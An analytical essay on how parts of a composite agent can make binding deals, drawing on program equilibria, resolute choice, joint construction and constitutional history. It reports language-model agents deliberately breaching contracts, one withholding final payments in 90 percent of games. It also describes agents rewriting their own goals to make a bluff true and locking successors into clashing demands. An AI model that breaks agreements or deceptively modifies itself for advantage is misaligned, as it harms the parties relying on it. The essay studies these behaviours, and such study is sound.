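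Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first find a proof about the other. They can do so because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Suppose a formal system can prove that if it contains a proof of some statement, then that statement is true. According to the theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report putting a version of this case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. Around 95 percent guessed incorrectly that the search for a proof would fail and the programs would defect.

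If John and David each submit a FairBot, the argument runs as follows:

1. If there is a proof that David's program will keep the deal, John's program will find it and keep the deal. The same is true with the names reversed. Both facts follow from the programs' text.
2. Anyone who had a proof that both programs will keep the deal could derive a proof about each one separately. So if there is a proof that both will keep it, both programs find what they are looking for, and both keep it.
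3. The formal system can prove everything in step 2. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore also prove that both programs will keep the deal.
4. Each program finds the proof it needs and keeps the deal.

Step 2 covers only what would happen if a proof existed. Löb's theorem supplies the proof, using a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence can be verified, both programs will keep the deal." Suppose the programs can verify this sentence. Then they can also verify that both will keep the deal, and verifying that makes them keep it. So if the sentence can be verified, both programs will keep the deal. This conclusion is the sentence itself, so the reasoning verifies the sentence, and the programs keep the deal.

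The same argument can't show that two FairBots will break the deal, because a FairBot breaks it only when it fails to find a proof that the other will keep it. Critch and colleagues also consider a program that keeps the deal unless it can prove that the other will break it. Two copies of this program break the deal, although it sounds more generous than FairBot. Each copy breaks the deal if it finds a proof that the other will, and Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists.

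| Program | Against a copy of itself | Against one that always keeps the deal | Against one that always breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the deal only with an exact copy | Both keep | Breaks it alone | Both break |
| FairBot | Both keep | Both keep | Both break |
| PrudentBot | Both keep | Breaks it alone | Both break |
| Keeps the deal unless it can prove the other will break it | Both break | Both keep | Both break |

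PrudentBot adds a test to FairBot by also requiring a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. Barasz and colleagues prefer it because FairBot cooperates with programs that would have cooperated anyway, and so misses the gain from defecting against them. This advantage is doubtful among the parts of one agent, since it gives each part a reason to be less dependable.

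### What the programs need

FairBot keeps a deal only if it can prove that its partner will keep it too. If David's program would keep the deal but its code is too complex to analyse, John's FairBot finds no proof and breaks the deal. Agents that deal with FairBots therefore have a reason to make their code easy to analyse.

The programs also need enough computing power. A real program has to stop searching for proofs at some point, and if it considers only proofs of up to ten characters, it can't even prove that a program whose only instruction is to defect will defect. Critch and colleagues show that two such programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Trying every possible string in order would take impractically long, but the programs could start with the proof that is known to work.

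The two programs can use different programming languages, and even different axioms, if they share enough logic to prove each step of the argument. Each program's logic must also prove only true statements, because a FairBot that could prove falsehoods might cooperate with a defector. The programs can make a deal without being certain of each other's actions. If each looks for a proof that the other will keep the deal with a probability of at least 90 percent, and then keeps it with that probability itself, both keep it at least 80 percent of the time.

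A program could also simulate the other program instead of proving things about it. But if each simulates the other simulating it, neither ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld solves this by having each program cooperate outright with some small probability, so the chain of simulations eventually ends. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that programs that rely on simulation can't reach all of Tennenholtz's equilibria unless they can access the same random numbers.

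None of this helps if the players can replace their programs later. On a mushroom night, John would like to swap his FairBot for a program that vetoes the anchovy, and David's program has nothing left to decide. Tennenholtz avoids this problem because his players hand over their programs and take no further part. Each player can learn what to expect by reading the code, but the players are committed only because the code stays fixed.

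Critch and colleagues imagine two institutions whose rules and culture lead each to cooperate once it knows that the other will. After inspecting each other thoroughly, the institutions sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. The statement adds no enforcement, and the prediction comes true because of how the institutions already work. If either could quietly change its rules after the inspection, the other would have little reason to believe the prediction.

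### Keeping to a plan one has reason to drop

John might instead keep his promise because he is the kind of person who carries out his plans. His difficulty is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls a dynamic choice problem, in which each choice seems to serve someone's concerns but the whole series serves them badly. Vetoing the anchovy is John's best choice on any mushroom night, but David expects the veto, so John never gets the deal.

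In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen defends what he calls resolute choice, in which an agent adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and sticks to it even when it would later gain by departing from it. This is harder for John than for Petersen's resolute planner, because John has to accept a pizza he clearly likes less, while the planner's plan only settled choices between options it didn't rank.

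David Gauthier applied a similar idea to cooperation between people. His constrained maximiser keeps a mutually beneficial agreement with anyone it expects to do the same, and otherwise pursues its own interest. He argued that becoming such a person is rational because others can partly see a person's disposition and will exclude cheats from their agreements.

How well the friends need to read each other depends on the payoffs of the pizza deal. Suppose they decide whether to keep the deal before they know the starting pizza, David keeps it only if he thinks John will, and John can tell what David has decided. David recognises a sincere John with probability *p*, and mistakes an insincere John for a sincere one with probability *q*. Being sincere is then worth 0.5*p* to John and being insincere is worth *q*, so John does better by being sincere if *p* is more than twice *q*. If David is equally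 accurate whether John is sincere or not, he has to be right more than two thirds of the time.

In an appendix to their study of contracts between AI agents, Sajja and colleagues prove a related result. Suppose the customer and the supplier would each gain 20 from a catering contract if it were honored. If the supplier took the money and delivered nothing, it would gain 50 and the customer would lose 30. A customer who can see the supplier's plan will refuse to sign if the plan is to cheat, so a resolute supplier does best by planning to deliver and then delivering.

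The result doesn't cover milder cheating. If the supplier planned to skimp a little, gaining 25 and leaving the customer with 15, the customer would still prefer signing to having no contract. Skimping would then be the supplier's best plan, and being resolute would only make the supplier carry it out. Each party can discourage the other's cheating by planning to stop performing as soon as the other does, but this works poorly near the end of a contract, when little is left to withhold.

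The standard objection to resolute choice is that it is irrational to carry out a plan one now has reason to drop. John made his promise to get David's in return. The deal runs for only one night, so once John is looking at a mushroom pizza, keeping his promise gains him nothing, and he would be giving up a pizza he prefers out of loyalty to the plan. Derek Parfit argued that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally, and on this view Gauthier has shown only that the disposition is worth having. In *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory*, Bermúdez argues that making room for resolve creates a conflict between two tasks of a theory of rationality, assessing choices and guiding them.

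Gauthier and McClennen reply that we should judge a way of choosing by how well people do when they use it. A John who reconsiders every plan must either go without the deal or pay for a device that binds him, while a resolute John gets the deal without one. This seems a good reason to want to be resolute, but it doesn't answer Parfit, who could accept all of it.

Gauthier later defended a more modest position, that one should stick to a plan only as long as doing so leaves one better off than if one had never adopted it. On this view, a customer who has received a good meal should still pay for it, but John needn't give way on a single mushroom night, when doing so leaves him worse off than if there had been no deal. The position therefore supports exchanges that benefit both sides however things turn out, but not deals that benefit both only in expectation.

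For a composite agent, whether the parts have resolve may matter more than whether resolve is rational. If John keeps his promises and David knows this, their deal holds whether or not it is rational for John to keep them.

### A simple self and a cleverer successor

Gauthier's argument depends on David's ability to predict John. In *Coalitional agency*, Richard Ngo doubts that such prediction is reliable when the parties are earlier and later versions of an agent that is becoming more intelligent. The earlier version would usually be too simple to predict whether the later one will keep a commitment. So the later version can't argue that it must keep the commitment because the earlier one would have foreseen a breach and refused to cooperate. The later version may also be under great pressure to break the commitment, especially if the earlier one was badly mistaken about the world.

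Ngo describes a medieval believer whose main goal is to get his soul into heaven and who later learns that souls don't exist. If he had promised to spend half his income on prayers for his soul, his wiser self would find the promise expensive and pointless.

Proofs don't obviously help either. A FairBot with a low limit on proof length will fail to prove anything useful about a much more complicated program, so it will defect even if that program is loyal. The later self could make part of itself simple enough for the earlier self to check, but the later self doesn't exist yet when the earlier one has to decide.

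Ngo suggests that a kind of symmetry might replace prediction. If I break my past self's commitments, my future self may break mine. Every version of the agent gains if all of them are loyal to their predecessors, so many agents might settle on keeping commitments as the natural policy. Old promises also tend to become easier to keep. Someone who promised 100 when they had 1,000 will hardly miss it once they have 100,000.

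This is more a hope than an argument, and Ngo presents it as a question for research. My successor can break my commitments whether or not I kept my predecessor's, so my loyalty protects me only if it makes my successor more loyal. It could do this by building a habit or a tradition, much as remembering a lapse can damage a person's confidence in their own will. But if my successor decides independently, my loyalty is at most a sign of what it will do. A last version, which expects no successor, would have no such reason to be loyal.

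### Handing everything to a joint successor

Two agents that can't trust each other's promises might both replace themselves through secure joint construction, an idea that originated with Tim Freeman. An agent that wants to prove what program it runs agrees to be replaced by a new agent, and the other party watches every step as the replacement is built to run that program. The old agent then hands over all its resources to the replacement and shuts down.

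Two agents can use the same method to merge. They agree on a program that serves both their goals, watch together as a successor is built to run it, and give the successor everything they own. If John and David did this, their successor would accept anchovy on mushroom nights, and John would no longer exist as a separate agent with a veto. The method doesn't need resolve or repeated dealing, but each party must be sure that the other has handed over everything and shut down.

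Joint construction also requires that the agents understand what they have built. If the program contains an explicit utility function, they can read it and combine their own functions in it. If the program is a large neural network that nobody can interpret, they can watch its construction and still not know how it will behave.

Ngo objects that each agent could first change itself to get better terms. Suppose two agents have 10 to divide and would normally split it evenly. One of them claims that it would be so angry at getting less than 7 that it would rather have nothing. This may begin as a lie, but the agent can rewrite itself to make it true, and joint construction will then confirm it. The other agent's best option is now to accept 3. Judged by its original goals, the first agent is 2 better off, so joint construction has rewarded it for changing its goals when the method was supposed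 to reward honesty.

One reply is that the agents should negotiate on the basis of their original goals, which they could reconstruct from records of how each agent was made. Ngo doubts they could do this reliably, because agents that are better at detecting deception will tend to face agents that are better at deceiving. Another is that agents might learn to reveal their inner workings to each other, each on condition that the other does the same. This would expose a bluff, but if an agent had already made its bluff true, the others would also need to see its history to detect that.

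If both agents change themselves in this way, they may lose everything. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a contested resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out. The demands then total 120 percent, and neither successor can back down. A greater ability to commit makes this failure worse, because agents less able to bind themselves could still have compromised.

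The parts of one agent face the same danger whenever moving first is an advantage. An ambitious part might sign a person up for three years of evening classes in the same week that a sociable part promises those evenings to a choir. Both parts would have done better to make their commitments lapse if they clashed with another, though each part would then have given up the advantage of moving first.

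### Contracts between language-model agents

Two studies from 2026 tested whether language-model agents keep agreements with each other. In the catering study by Sajja and colleagues, an AI customer and an AI supplier negotiated a contract, then alternated payments and deliveries for eleven weeks. Three recent models were tested in every pairing, across six environments with different levels of uncertainty. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but 15 percent of the contracts left at least one side worse off than with no deal.

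The researchers tested whether the models kept their word by giving them 180 ready-made contracts and pairing them with simple programs instead of each other. One program kept the contract until the other side broke it, then stopped performing. This should deter early breaches but not late ones, and the results fit that prediction. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, playing the customer, broke the contract first in 90 percent of games, typically by withholding the last payment after all the food had arrived. It finished with an average of 366, compared with 344 for a customer program that complied. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed about 94 percent of customers' breaches as deliberate. The models had instructions to maximise their own utility, so the results show how they behave with that goal and no other reason to be loyal.

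In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) compared forms of contract. Two players cross a four-by-four board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. One starts with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue. A player who reaches the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for every leftover chip, and otherwise gets nothing. The players can promise to supply chips for each other's moves, but nothing makes them keep those promises.

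Six models released in 2025 each played against a copy of itself on 80 boards. Without contracts, players failed to make 32 percent of the payments they had promised. Players could then negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, a program made the agreed payments automatically, and a player who couldn't pay scored zero. In another, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and a separate AI judge decided at each move whether it applied.

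On boards where neither player could reach the goal alone, the results were as follows.

| Type of agreement | Games in which both players reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Unenforced promises only | 61 percent |
| The same, plus a contract carried out by a program | 79 percent |
| The same, plus a contract in ordinary language, applied by a judge | 46 percent |

Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually not quite enough to finish. Players with a contract in ordinary language then proposed fewer than half as many further trades as players with the other kind, often because they thought the contract was sufficient. The poor result for ordinary language therefore doesn't show that vague contracts are hard to enforce. The figures also come from a small game that most models played only once on each board with each type of contract.

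On boards where only one player needed help, the automatic contract raised the weaker player's average score by 68 percent. The stronger player did not gain significantly, so it had little reason to sign.

These experiments are limited evidence about the parts of a single agent. The automatic contract worked because Wyse and colleagues built an enforcer into the rules: the game itself moved the chips. Parts of one agent have no similar enforcer unless the agent's own structure provides it. The players were also copies of the same model, about as alike as two agents can be, yet in one model's games 94 percent of promised payments never arrived. Some of those players may have run out of chips, but likeness alone evidently didn't make them reliable. They couldn't read each other's code, and each had its own score to maximise.

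Parts of one agent may predict each other more easily than two separate models can, because they share a memory and can notice a plan to cheat as it forms, which would make resolve more effective. But resolve and proof both require a part that can hold a plan and understand what the others will do. Ngo finds it plausible that the high-level parts of an AI system, such as those that correspond to broad worldviews, could have this sort of awareness, but less plausible that simpler parts could. An ambition might be able to keep a promise this way, but a craving for a cigarette probably can't, so the rest of the person would have to bind it from outside, for example by not keeping cigarettes in the house.

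## Constitutions that hold without an outside enforcer

Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A smoker who keeps no cigarettes in the house is doing the same kind of thing. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the social theorist Jon Elster suggested that a society can bind itself in a similar way with a constitution. In a calm moment, the society makes certain decisions harder, for instance by requiring a two-thirds majority, because it expects to want them later and then regret them.

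Elster took much of this back in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). People who write constitutions mostly bind others, such as their rivals and later generations, rather than themselves as Ulysses did. Elster cites the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who held that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only each other. Ulysses also had a crew with wax in their ears, who couldn't hear him order them to untie him. A society has no such crew, because whoever enforces its constitution belongs to the society and may come to prefer breaking the rules.

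A person has one advantage over a society, because they can hand their car keys to a friend or lock their savings in a bank. But if the person consists of subagents, Seip's remark may still apply. John and David each give up a veto to get the other to do the same, so each binds himself and expects to gain. A craving for cigarettes is not party to any agreement and gets nothing in return, so the rest of the person governs it. One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether the bound part would have agreed beforehand.

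When the parts of a composite agent have no friend or bank to enforce their agreements, they are in the same position as a state, which has no court above it. Their rules can hold only if the parts themselves have reason to uphold them.

### When one group stands by

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. A ruler faces two groups of citizens, A and B, who can stop abuses only by acting together. In an invented example, each group has 10 a year after tax, and the ruler gets 2 a year from lawful taxes. The ruler can also seize 3 from one group. Resisting costs a group 1. If both groups resist, the victim recovers its 3 and the ruler loses power, but if only one resists, the resistance fails.

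After the ruler seizes 3 from B, the results for that year are as follows.

| | B resists | B gives in |
|---|---|---|
| **A resists** | A 9, B 9, ruler 0 | A 9, B 7, ruler 5 |
| **A stands by** | A 10, B 6, ruler 5 | A 10, B 7, ruler 5 |

If only this year matters, A does better by standing by, whatever B does. B can foresee this and gives in. A has a reason to resist only if abandoning B now means that B will abandon A later. If the ruler would then rob one group each year, chosen at random, A would lose an average of 1.5 a year. Giving up 1 to resist now is worthwhile for A if its yearly discount factor is at least 0.4.

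The ruler can make resistance less likely by sharing the proceeds. If A gets 1 of the 3 for standing by, it gives up 2 by resisting. A future without B's help is also less harmful to A, which would lose 3 in some years but gain 1 in others, so the threshold rises to 2/3. If A is sure that B will always be the victim, A will not resist, however patient it is.

B has to judge what A will do, because if B resists alone it loses 1 and achieves nothing. With these numbers, B resists if it thinks there is at least a one-third chance that A will join in. If B lost 6 instead of 1 in a failed revolt, the chance would have to be at least three quarters.

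A written constitution can help here even though it adds no force. Suppose both groups would fight theft, but A considers a wartime levy a lawful tax and B considers it theft. The ruler can then collect the levy from B without facing joint resistance. If both groups know of a rule that requires an assembly's consent for every tax, each can be more confident that the other will see an unapproved levy as a breach. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* finds broad agreement among economists that a self-enforcing constitution needs clear public limits of this kind. Such a constitution must also benefit both the ruler and the citizens who agree to it, and serve the interests of every politically important group.

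The timing of a breach matters as well as its clarity. England's Bill of Rights of 1689 forbade the king to keep a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. In *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, Cox (2012) points out that a king who wanted to crush Parliament by force would now have to break the law early, while his opponents still had time to organise.

The events that led to the Bill of Rights resemble Weingast's model. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast 1989) describes how the Crown rewrote the charters of English towns in the 1680s to keep its opponents, the Whigs, out of Parliament. In the mid-1680s, the boroughs with new charters returned 104 members, only one of whom was a Whig. The Crown's supporters did not stop this. But James II turned on them too between 1686 and 1688, and they joined the Whigs in removing him in the Glorious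 Revolution.

The same reasoning can apply to ordinary law. In *What is Law?* (2012), Hadfield and Weingast model a society without police, in which people deter wrongdoing only through collective punishment, such as refusing to deal with a cheat. Each person needs a reason to take part, and they all need to agree about who deserves punishment. In a review, *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), they argue that an institution can supply this agreement just by announcing what counts as wrong, provided that its rules are clear, stable, open and universal. They admit that they don't yet know how to create such an order where none exists.

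In a composite agent, a shared understanding of what counts as a broken promise might be enough to serve as a court. If a person's parts agree to protect the weekend, "no work on Sundays" is easier to uphold than "not too much work", because the parts are less likely to disagree about whether one of them has broken it.

### Leaders who want to be removable

Weingast's ruler would prefer no limits. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) shows why someone still trying to become a ruler might want them.

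In Myerson's example, leaders compete for an island that yields 90 a year. Challengers arrive once every five years on average, and a leader needs captains to defeat them. Each battle costs a captain 5. If both sides have 30 captains, the odds are even, and captains will fight only if the leader promises each of them at least 2.5 a year for as long as the leader rules. Paying all 30 costs 75 a year, so the leader keeps 15.

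After winning, the leader could keep all 90 and pay nobody. With future income discounted at 5 percent a year, the leader's options are worth the following amounts.

| After winning, the leader | If the captains can only refuse to fight next time | If the captains can bring the leader down at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pays the captains | 100 | 100 |
| Keeps everything | 360 | 0 |

If the captains can only refuse to fight next time, they know that the leader will cheat them, so they won't fight. A leader without captains has no chance against a rival with 30. If the captains can bring the leader down at once, the promise is believable, and the leader has an even chance of winning something worth 100. Before the battle, the leader is therefore better off being removable, but afterwards the leader would like to escape the arrangement, as John would on a mushroom night.

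The captains get this power by talking to each other. Myerson calls a leader absolute if each captain deals with the leader separately and never learns how the leader treats the others. An absolute leader who cheats one captain loses only that captain's support, and in the example can't recruit anyone against a rival with more than about 12 captains. If the captains meet regularly at a court, a leader who cheats one of them loses the trust of all. If they would respond only by refusing to fight for the leader at the next challenge, the leader can recruit against rivals with up to about 16 captains. To match a rival with 30, the leader needs a court whose loss of confidence would lead to an immediate challenge.

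The 29 captains who have been paid would desert over one who hasn't, because nobody wants to fight for a leader whom others are about to abandon. In the example, even a leader who offered captains the island's entire revenue couldn't attract them to a force of fewer than about six. Each captain's loyalty depends on what they expect the others to do, so a public breach can destroy the loyalty of all of them.

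This protection covers only the members of the court, so a leader can cheat people whom the captains regard as outsiders without losing support. The captains also need some control over recruitment, because a leader who could replace them freely would have no reason to pay them for past service. If the captains insist on equal shares for everyone, they will prefer a smaller group. In the same numerical example, competing groups of equals settle at 18 members each instead of 30, which makes them weaker.

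Myerson acknowledges that rulers such as Stalin terrorised their own courts. A tyrant can do this by making courtiers too suspicious of each other to act together. The model treats such cases as exceptions in which early supporters misjudged the leader. It also assumes that every regime eventually faces a challenge it can't survive without willing help. A ruler who no longer needs such help has no reason to want a court.

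### Why power is hard to sell

Myerson's leader accepts limits to gain power, but a ruler who already has power might give it up in exchange for payment. According to the Coase theorem, people who can bargain without cost and enforce their agreements will reach an efficient outcome, whoever holds the rights at the start. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), Daron Acemoglu asked why bargaining over political power doesn't also lead to efficient outcomes.

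Suppose a ruler seizes 3 a year from the population, but the population loses 5 because people hide their wealth and invest less. If they paid the ruler 4 a year to stop, both sides would be 1 better off. But a ruler who keeps power can take the 4 and continue to seize wealth, while a ruler who gives up power cannot make the population keep paying. Acemoglu argues that neither side can make a believable promise, since no court stands above the state to enforce the deal.

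A single payment at the handover would make promises unnecessary. But with a yearly discount factor of 0.9, the ruler's takings are worth 30 today, and people who have been hiding their wealth and investing little may not be able to raise that much at once.

A laboratory experiment, *The Political Coase Theorem*, supports the general argument. Players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even when committing required them to redistribute power.

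Another possibility is to pay in instalments while each side keeps some power over the other. After the Glorious Revolution, Parliament granted the new king, William III, customs revenue for six months, then for another six months, a year, four years and five years. It had granted Charles II and James II the same revenue for life. Each time a grant was about to expire, William had to make a new deal or lose more than a fifth of his income. Parliament didn't have to trust him for long, and he had reason to expect more money if he behaved well.

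### English debt before and after 1688

Government borrowing is a good test of whether such arrangements work, because lenders lose money if they trust the wrong ruler. Before 1688 they often lost it. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. At the end of the year he paid the interest but refused to repay the loan, and the lenders didn't get their money back until 1628. North and Weingast think that concern for future credit wasn't enough to make kings repay, because wars were so expensive and a king who might soon lose his throne cared little about being able to borrow later.

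After 1688, government debt rose from about £1 million, or 2 to 3 percent of national income, to nearly £17 million in 1697, or about 40 percent. By 1720 it was £54 million. Interest on the government's long-term loans fell from 14 percent in 1693 to between 6 and 8 percent by the end of the decade, and to 3 percent in the 1730s.

North and Weingast credit the new constitution. The king now needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, he could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against him, and he knew from James II's overthrow that he could be deposed. Only the Crown could propose spending and only Parliament could approve it, so each could block the other, which limited Parliament's power to seize people's property itself. In 1694 the government's creditors also formed the Bank of England, which handled the government's loans. If the government had stopped paying interest,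 the Bank would have had to stop its own payments, and the government would have lost access to new money.

Later studies dispute this explanation. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*, find that interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of war and instability. British rates moved with Dutch rates, and Britain did not borrow more cheaply than countries that protected property less well. Other critics, whom Cox discusses, argue that few of the rules of 1689 were new. The historian Stephan Epstein attributed the fall in interest rates to financial methods that much of the continent already used.

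Cox replies that interest rates are a poor measure of trust. A high rate gives an unreliable ruler more reason to default, so wary lenders mainly limit how much they lend and for how long. He finds much sharper changes in other measures.

| | Before the revolution | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of royal income that Parliament could cut off, discounted for delay | 7 percent (James II) | 69 percent (William and Mary) |
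| Loans Parliament authorised per year, as a share of royal income | 5.3 percent (1685–88) | 74.8 percent (1688–90) |
| Tax receipts | £1.53 million a year on average (1665–85) | More than double that by 1695, triple by 1700 |
| Long-term government debt | None | £1.2 million in 1695, £29.6 million in 1715 |

War with France explains some of the increase, but loans authorised by Parliament still came to 46.4 percent of royal income in 1699 and 1700, after the war ended. The figures are good evidence that the new arrangement let the Crown raise far more money, but weaker evidence about which part of the arrangement was responsible, because Parliament's control of revenue, new kinds of debt and the demands of war all arrived within a few years of each other.

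Cox doubts that the threat of removing the king had much influence. Deposing a king is dangerous, and cutting off his money in wartime might lose the war. Parliament gradually found a less risky penalty, threatening to withhold money unless the king dismissed a minister it objected to. In Myerson's model, supporters must be able to remove the leader, but in practice a smaller penalty may deter more because people more readily believe it will be used.

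Cox also disagrees with North and Weingast about what Parliament could veto. In his account, Parliament could block new loans but couldn't always prevent a default. If the taxes set aside for a loan fell short, repayment required a new tax, and either the king or Parliament could cause a default by refusing to agree to one. Likewise, a member of any veto committee can stop the others from acting, but can't use the veto to make them do something they have promised.

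*What we can learn from the early history of sovereign debt* (2015) argues that European states managed to establish long-term debt when their political institutions favoured creditors. In England, a Parliament that represented the wealthy bound the king to repay his lenders. The money came largely from duties on imports, coal and other goods, and many of those who bore the cost had no vote. A constitution can therefore make promises to some groups more reliable at the expense of others.

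### Rules for the parts of one agent

A composite agent could borrow several of these methods. Its parts could agree on limits that are easy to recognise, and make sure that every part whose help they need gains from upholding those limits. They could also prefer small penalties to large ones. If an ambitious part works through a protected Sunday, for example, the other parts might not let it work the following Monday evening. That threat is easier to believe than a threat to abandon the person's career.

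The other parts could also grant power for short periods, giving the ambitious part control of every evening for one term at a time instead of three years. This limits how long they have to trust it, but exposes the ambitious part to hold-up whenever a grant runs out. Short grants therefore suit projects that produce results quickly, while longer projects need either a longer grant or terms agreed at the start.

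The parts of an agent might decide most things by majority but require unanimous consent to eliminate a part or take away its say. Li, Roland and Xie (2022), in *Hobbesian Wars and Separation of Powers*, model a king's council whose members can fight for the throne. The king can propose to persecute a member, and the council votes on it. Only a unanimity rule guarantees peace. Under any weaker rule, every member could fight for the throne in every round. This makes sense if becoming king is the only way to be safe from a vote to destroy you. Majority rule can still be better for ordinary plans, where unanimity would invite holdout.

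The comparison with states has limits, however. Myerson's captains have power because the leader needs them and they can refuse to fight, but some parts of a mind may be unable to refuse. If a person's curiosity keeps producing ideas whether or not it gets any time of its own, an ambitious part can use the ideas and ignore the curiosity. Such a part is like the outsiders at Myerson's court, whom the leader can cheat without consequence. It is safe only if another part cares about it or would consider its mistreatment a breach.

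The parts also have to notice a breach together. Members of a court can meet and compare complaints, but two parts of a mind may be active at different times. If each notices half of all breaches, independently of the other, both notice only a quarter. A shared memory could make this easier for a mind than for a country, unless the part that breaks the rules also controls what the person pays attention to. Someone absorbed in work may not notice for months that they have stopped seeing friends. *Elite Collective Agency and the State* (Ertürk, 2019) describes a similar problem for elites, who rely on the state to discipline defectors among them but must also deter it from abusing its power. If the parts of a mind rely on one part to watch for breaches, they need another way to detect breaches by that part.

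Finally, such a constitution needs parties that last. Weingast's groups may lose money, but they remain separate and still want it back. But a dominant part of a mind might change what the other parts want, or neglect them until they fade. Someone who gives up music for work may stop missing it after ten years, and then no part is left to object to the broken promise. The dominant part can also gain new allies, since a person who moves to another city for a job may develop ambitions they didn't have when the agreement was made. Myerson's captains can prevent something similar by controlling recruitment, but people can't easily stop themselves from acquiring new desires.

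Artificial agents might be able to redesign their parts deliberately, which would make such changes easier to regulate but also more dangerous. *Coalitional agency* points out that subagents would find it hard to trust a reorganisation imposed from the top. It compares a composite agent to the United States, which began as a coalition of states and has balanced their rights against central power ever since. But each state has its own territory and government, so it can keep defending its interests after losing a dispute. A subagent may have nothing comparable. If so, it must secure its place before another part becomes strong enough to rewrite it.

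## Whether an arbiter is the same thing as a single utility function

Suppose the parts of a composite agent secure their places, and an arbiter carries out every deal they make. The arbiter can be any part or mechanism of the agent that does this. For John and David, it could be the pizzeria, if it made the agreed swaps and ignored vetoes. Once nobody can break a deal, a single agent with a single utility function may seem to have replaced the committee.

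### The case for one utility function

Put as strongly as possible, the claim rests on three premises:

1. Subagents that can rely on enforcement will sign an efficient deal, because otherwise they could all do better by signing a different one.
2. If deals can include lotteries, every efficient deal gives the highest available total for some weighted sum of the subagents' utilities.
3. An arbiter that carries out the deal therefore does what an agent with that sum as its utility function would do.

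*Why Not Subagents?* reaches a similar conclusion by filling in missing rankings three options at a time. The version with weights is more informative because it expresses the new utility function as a sum of the members' own, each multiplied by that member's bargaining weight.

We can see why efficient deals maximise weighted sums by plotting the plans in the pizza deal with equally likely starting pizzas. Each plan is a point, with David's average utility on the horizontal axis and John's on the vertical. The four plans are the corners of a four-sided figure. A lottery between two plans gives a point on the line between them, so with lotteries the friends can reach every point in the figure. The efficient points lie along its upper right boundary.

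Suppose we place a ruler beyond that boundary, sloping down to the right, and slide it towards the figure without turning it. All the points along the ruler have the same weighted sum, and its slope depends on the ratio of David's weight to John's, so the first point it touches has the highest sum for those weights. Because the figure has no dents, we can make the ruler touch any point on the upper right boundary by choosing the right slope. Mathematicians call a line that touches a figure this way a supporting line.

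| Plan | David, John | Sum if David's weight is 1/4 | Sum if it is 1/2 | Sum if it is 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never swap | 2, 1.5 | 1.63 | 1.75 | 1.88 |
| Always swap | 2.5, 2 | 2.13 | **2.25** | 2.38 |
| Swap only mushroom for anchovy | 3, 1 | 1.5 | 2 | **2.5** |
| Swap only anchovy for pepperoni | 1.5, 2.5 | **2.25** | 2 | 1.75 |

The friends' contract requires always swapping, which ranks highest in a weighted sum of their utilities whenever David's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3. The sum ranks anchovy above mushroom when his weight is above 1/3, and pepperoni above anchovy when it is below 2/3. Never swapping doesn't rank highest at any weight.

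These weights don't measure power by themselves, because the two men's utilities have no common unit. If we doubled all of John's utilities, his preferences would stay the same, but the range for David's weight would become 1/2 to 4/5.

The friends have to judge efficiency before they know the starting pizza. Even the vetoes look efficient when judged one night at a time. Keeping mushroom instead of taking anchovy is best if David's weight is below 1/3, and keeping anchovy instead of taking pepperoni is best if it is above 2/3. No single weight supports both choices. The contract benefits the friends by making them use the same weight on both kinds of night.

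Lotteries matter because they make the set of achievable payoffs convex. Suppose two subagents can choose an option worth 4 to the first and nothing to the second, the reverse, or a compromise worth 1.5 to each. Without lotteries, the compromise is efficient, but it doesn't maximise any weighted sum of their payoffs. If the weights are one half each, the compromise scores 1.5 and the other two options score 2. If the weights are unequal but still sum to 1, the compromise still scores 1.5 and one of the others scores more than 2. A fair coin toss between those two options gives each subagent 2 on average, so the compromise is no longer efficient when lotteries are allowed.

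But the loser of the toss gets nothing, and so has an incentive to break the deal. If the subagents can't hold the loser to it, they might reasonably settle for the compromise, and then no set of weights describes what they do. The step from efficiency to a weighted sum therefore depends on enforcement.

### What Harsanyi assumed

*Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) contains the best-known theorem about weighted sums. The theorem assumes that each member of a society has preferences over lotteries that satisfy the axioms of expected utility, that the society's preferences satisfy them too, and that the society finds two lotteries equally good whenever every member does. It follows that the society's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant.

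The proof starts by listing the members' expected utilities for each lottery. Two lotteries with the same list are equally good for every member, so they are equally good for society, and society's utility can depend only on the list. A coin toss between two lotteries gives a list halfway between their lists. Because society also maximises expected utility, the toss has a value to society halfway between the values of the two lotteries. A function that behaves this way for every possible toss must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant.

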